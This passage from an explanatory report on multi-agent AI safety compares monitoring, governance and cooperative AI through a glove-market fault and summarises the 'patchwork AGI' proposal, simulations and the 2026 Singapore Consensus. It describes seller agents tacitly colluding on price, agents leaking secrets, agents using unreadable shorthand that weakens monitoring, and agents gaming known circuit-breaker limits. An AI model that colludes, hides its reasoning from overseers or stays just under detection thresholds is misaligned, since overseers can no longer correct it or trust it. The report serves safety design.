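| **What information it needs** | Records of actions and messages, preferably from every owner | Agents' owners, the cause of the harm and its cost | What each party wants, and whether agents kept their promises |
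| **What it addresses best** | Miscoordination that causes a surge or duplicated work, and collusion among one owner's agents | Collusion between companies | Miscoordination and conflict |
| **How it fails** | False alarms, slow reviewers and gaps between owners' records | Slow decisions, outdated rules and owners nobody can identify | Agents cooperate against outsiders, or some owners don't take part |

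The row on what each approach addresses best is a judgement based on uneven evidence. Contracts and mediators did well in games about conflict, and fines did well against collusion in simulated markets. Both results come from small experiments with clear payoffs.

### A fault in an online market

Suppose agents for 300 restaurants buy supplies from agents for 40 wholesalers in an online market. The restaurants normally buy a total of 600 boxes of disposable gloves a day at £8 a box, and the wholesalers hold 5,000 boxes in total. Of the restaurants' agents, 180 use the same stock-counting tool. One morning, a faulty update makes the tool report that each of their restaurants has run out of gloves and needs 100 boxes. Within 90 seconds, all 180 agents try to order that amount. Each order costs £800, which is below every agent's £1,000 limit, but the orders add up to 18,000 boxes, a month's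 normal demand.

As stocks fall, the four wholesalers that sell most of the gloves raise their price to £12. Prices often rise in a shortage, so this alone proves little. But a week later stocks are back to normal, and all four still charge £12.

With monitoring, the market operator would record every order beforehand, learn what a normal day looks like, and could then set a circuit breaker to freeze glove sales when orders reach 3,000 boxes in ten minutes. No restaurant could do this alone, because each sees only its own £800 order. During the rush, two orders arrive every second, so the breaker stops sales after 30 orders, or 15 seconds. Afterwards, the operator can trace the orders to the tool if the log shows which tool each agent used. It can also see that the four sellers kept the same high price after the shortage ended.

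The breaker would miss a slower fault. If the tool had instead added 10% to every order, the restaurants could have overspent for months without tripping the breaker. Monitoring also can't settle who pays for the 3,000 boxes already sold, or whether the four sellers broke the law.

Governance could have reduced the number of faulty orders. For example, the market's terms could have required suppliers to give each update to ten customers a day before everyone else, which would have limited the first day's faulty orders to 1,000 boxes. During the rush, courts and regulators are too slow, so only decisions made in advance matter, such as the operator's right to halt sales without being sued. Afterwards, the terms determine whether restaurants may return the gloves and whether the tool's supplier has to compensate anyone. A competition authority can ask the four wholesalers for their agents'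 instructions, but it may still find no unlawful agreement if the agents only responded to public prices. While it investigates, the extra £4 a box costs the restaurants up to £16,800 a week.

Cooperative AI would help the agents share scarce stock. Without a rationing rule, the first 50 orders take all 5,000 boxes. A rule that divides the stock equally among the 180 orders gives each about 28 boxes. But this doesn't correct the mistake, because 28 boxes is still two weeks' supply, and the other 120 restaurants get nothing if they order later. Letting the agents talk to each other might even make things worse, since an agent that asks the others would hear that they had run out too and might take this as confirmation. A deposit wouldn't help either, because it deters agents from booking goods they don't intend to take, and these agents intend to take the gloves.

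Cooperation among the sellers is the problem. The market could change their payoffs by letting restaurants pool a month's orders and award them to one wholesaler. A seller that undercuts the others would then win orders for 18,000 boxes at once, instead of gaining a few orders before the others respond. But the restaurants would have to agree on one product and delivery schedule, and small wholesalers might not be able to fill such a large order.

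### What the approaches share

All these measures depend on agent infrastructure. A log entry might show that at 9:03 a.m. agent 212, acting for a particular café, ordered 100 boxes based on version 4.2 of the stock tool. The circuit breaker needs the quantity and time, an arbitrator needs the tool's version to decide who is liable, and the rationing rule needs the café's verified identity so that a restaurant with five agents can't claim five shares. Similarly, the operator can use the payment system to hold suspicious payments, collect fines and pay compensation under a contract.

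People who disagree about which approach matters most can therefore still agree to build the same infrastructure. Reid and colleagues argue for starting early because the infrastructure will be cheaper to build while few agents operate on the open web, and adding it later may be impossible. But a failure in the identity registry or the log would weaken all three approaches at once.

### Distributional AGI Safety

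*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, combines monitoring, governance and cooperative AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Much safety research assumes that one developer will build such a system and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI might instead emerge first from a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this "patchwork AGI".

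Their example is a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. A large enough network might cover most human skills this way. It could also be cheaper than a single general model, since companies have little reason to pay for the most capable model when a specialised one is good enough.

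General capability could then appear without anyone releasing a new model. For example, a better coordinating agent might suddenly make existing agents much more useful to one another. No single developer would be responsible for testing the result, so Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards around the network as well as inside each agent. They propose four layers of defence.

| Layer | Measures | What people have tried |
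|---|---|---|
| **Market design** | Controlled connections to the outside world; rewards for safe behaviour and charges for harm; tamper-resistant records; circuit breakers; identities tied to legal owners; reputation and deposits; automated contracts; permissions based on roles; filters for malicious content; limits on sudden growth in capability | Simulations of several measures, contracts and fines in games, and early identity and payment protocols |
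| **Baseline agent safety** | Resistance to attacks; reliable shutdown; a sandbox for each agent; alignment with human intentions; decisions that people can inspect; defences against malicious prompts | Developers already use versions of these, with known weaknesses |
| **Monitoring and oversight** | Real-time tracking of system-wide risks; independent human overseers; detection of emerging general capability; adversarial testing; tools for tracing failures | Experiments on detecting collusion and tracing failures, with mixed results |
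| **Regulation** | Liability for harm by groups; common standards; insurance; limits on concentrated power; international coordination; protection against capture of the infrastructure | General liability law, voluntary standards and guidance, but few rules written for groups of agents |

The market layer relies heavily on prices. For example, agents that share a database can fill it with repetitive summaries, making it slower and less accurate, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with how much an entry repeats existing ones. An agent would pay a lot to add text that is 95% redundant and little to add something new. They acknowledge that some repetition is useful, so each kind of database would need its own way of valuing entries.

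Other measures make bad behaviour costly. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. The market could also certify agents that run thorough safety checks. These checks take time and money, so cheaper, less careful agents could drive out safe ones unless a certificate lets the safe ones charge more.

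To detect patchwork AGI itself, overseers would look for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, especially if the same agents keep working closely together and acquiring resources. Nobody has shown that this would work. Riedl's coordination tests, for instance, could detect a tendency across many groups but could rarely identify coordination in a particular group.

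### What simulations of the market measures found

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated several of the market measures in groups of five to ten agents, most of which followed fixed scripts. They estimated the probability *p* that each exchange was beneficial and calculated the group's harm score as the average of 1 − *p* across accepted exchanges, so an accepted exchange with a 60% chance of being beneficial counted as 0.4.

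Welfare was more than 40% lower in the scenario with strict rules than in the baseline, and the group was no safer. But the strict-rules scenario also had different payoffs and a larger share of badly behaved agents, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the rules.

Aiersilan and Savitt also varied one measure at a time. Charging agents heavily for the harm they were likely to cause others cut total welfare from +262 to −67 but didn't change the harm score. The baseline payoffs help explain this. Two agents in an exchange with *p* = 0.6 expect to gain 0.8 between them and to cause 0.8 of harm to others. If each has to pay for all the harm, they pay 1.6 in total and end up 0.8 worse off. An agent that could adapt would avoid such exchanges, but one with a fixed script pays the charge and continues. The result shows that charges can fail when agents don't respond to them, but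 it provides little evidence about agents that do.

Circuit breakers also needed careful tuning. Very strict limits destroyed much of the system's value, while a better-chosen limit kept harm low with a moderate loss of welfare. These trials covered the market layer, so they don't show whether all four layers would work together.

The case for using several layers assumes that they fail independently, but layers that share infrastructure can fail together. If every layer relies on the same log and the log omits 1% of dangerous events, at least 1% of dangerous events will get through, however good the layers are otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that their layers need largely uncorrelated weaknesses, yet several of their measures rely on the same identities and records.

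### Doubts about patchwork AGI

The premise that groups of agents could together do everything people can is plausible, but current evidence for it is weak. Groups don't yet reliably outperform single agents. In Anthropic's tests, cooperating agents had no clear advantage in finding security flaws, and groups of four made worse decisions than a single agent that had all the facts. The Hugging Face incident showed that groups can divide up work, but doing everything people can would require much more than that.

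Single models are also improving quickly. Tomašev and colleagues argue that models' skills are patchy, noting that most could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours about half the time. If a single model becomes general before a network does, developers will face the more familiar problem first. But they may run thousands of copies of that model, so most of the proposed safeguards would remain useful.

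Tomašev and colleagues say that agents can coordinate well partly because they may be copies of one model. But a patchwork needs agents that complement one another, and copies share the same gaps in skill. Different tools and software can make copies specialise to some extent, though how far this can substitute for differences between models is an open question.

The pace also depends on how expensive it is to connect agents. If companies have to redesign their work and build a custom link for each pair of systems, the network will stay sparse and general capability will emerge late, if at all. Common protocols would lower these costs, and the network might then grow faster, before anyone has built the safeguards.

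If patchwork AGI emerged, people might not agree that it had, because it could develop gradually and might hire people for narrow or physical tasks. Tomašev and colleagues accept that almost any network looks general if it can ask a person for help. They would still count such a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and people only carried out assigned tasks. But it can be hard to tell who set a goal, as in the disputes about agents' posts on Moltbook.

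### Where the approaches conflict

**Logging and privacy.** Tomašev and colleagues propose a record in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one. If someone changed an old entry, the later codes would no longer match, so investigators could detect the tampering. But in the glove market, such a record could reveal every restaurant's suppliers and prices, and nobody could delete a customer's address from it. Owners could instead store the entries privately and publish only the codes. Investigators could still check that an entry was genuine, but the operator would no longer see orders arriving, so it could not run its circuit breaker. A reasonable compromise is to give the operator quantities and times immediately and disclose the other details only for an investigation.

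Less logging doesn't guarantee privacy, because agents also leak information to each other. Reid and colleagues report that even agents told to keep something private routinely reveal it while trying to be useful. For example, a restaurant's agent might disclose that the chef is in hospital when explaining why it can't accept a delivery on Tuesday. A pattern of offers and refusals over several rounds can also reveal a secret that no single message contains.

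Monitoring can also make cooperation less efficient. Agents may coordinate faster in a compressed shorthand that people can't read, and Reid and colleagues warn that training for greater capability can also make models' reasoning less readable. A company that requires its agents to use plain language may lose some speed, but it keeps one of the best current ways to spot deception.

**Standards and diversity.** Shared message formats prevent misunderstandings, but if every agent runs the same software, one fault can make them all fail together. If the market had required all 300 restaurants to use the faulty stock tool, they would have tried to order 30,000 boxes. If no tool had served more than 30 restaurants, those using the faulty one would have tried to order at most 3,000. Tomašev and colleagues want both common standards and protections for diversity. A market can have both if it standardises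 the messages and lets owners choose the model and software behind them. Small firms may still all choose the same free tool, so the operator should track how many agents depend on each one.

**Commitments and human correction.** The proposal includes automated contracts, which pay out when a program confirms that a task is complete, and reliable ways to shut agents down, but these can conflict. If a café's agent mistakenly signs an automated contract for 100 boxes, the contract may still pay the seller even after the owner notices and stops the agent. But if owners can cancel any contract for free, sellers can't rely on an agent's promises.

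A cancellation fee can reconcile the two. Suppose a seller earns £20 on a completed order and loses £60 in preparation costs on a cancelled one. Without a fee, the seller should accept an order only if the chance of cancellation is below 25%. A £60 fee covers the seller's loss, and the café can still correct its agent. This works for ordinary mistakes, but when an agent is doing serious harm, an overseer has to be able to stop it whether or not anyone can pay the fee.

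Halting a market because of a false alarm can cause damage. If closing the whole market for an hour costs £50,000 and would prevent a £500,000 loss when the alarm is real, closing it is worthwhile only if the chance of a real alarm is above 10%. The calculation changes if a hospital buys medicine in the same market. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with higher fees or slower service for the agents involved, and pausing all non-essential activity only as a last resort. Someone has to decide beforehand which activity is essential. Exempt agents will then need other safeguards, because the fault may affect them too.

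**Public rules and hidden limits.** Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the rules for their simulated market, so firms knew what would lead to a fine. Tomašev and colleagues argue for changing and partly hidden triggers, because agents could otherwise stay just below a known limit. For example, a hoarder can order 2,900 boxes if the breaker trips at 3,000. The market could publish its prohibitions and penalties but keep secret the exact level that triggers an investigation. Sellers could then use the published rules to challenge a penalty, but they wouldn't know how to avoid being checked.

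### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in May 2026, sets priorities for technical safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. The priorities cover assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

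Its concerns include interactions between agents, cyberattacks, biological weapons and abusive imagery. Its priorities for agents in the economy include testing several agents together under attack, watching them in real time with the ability to intervene, and identifying them so that people can trace their actions. These priorities belong mostly to monitoring and agent infrastructure.

The Consensus also calls for cooperative AI research on contracts, mediation and reputation. It notes that developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal with competing or hostile agents, and haven't yet applied methods from earlier multi-agent research to the most advanced systems. Unlike the paper by Tomašev and colleagues, it doesn't organise its recommendations around the possibility that AGI will emerge from a network of agents.

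The biggest difference is in governance. The Consensus deliberately leaves out policy research, so it says less about liability and procurement than the Cooperative AI Foundation's memo, which makes incentives one of its five areas. Yet the Consensus also gives a strong reason to work on incentives. It notes that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them.

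A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, such as limiting their permissions, keeping records and making sure people can interrupt them. Only one, multi-agent stability, is about failures that arise from interactions, and the report describes it as among the newest. The other nine would help each restaurant control its own agent, but every agent in the glove market stayed within its limits. Under the stability principle, developers should look for errors that can reach many agents through a shared component, which is how the stock tool caused the rush. Tests should also cover all the deployments that share such a component, which no restaurant could arrange alone.
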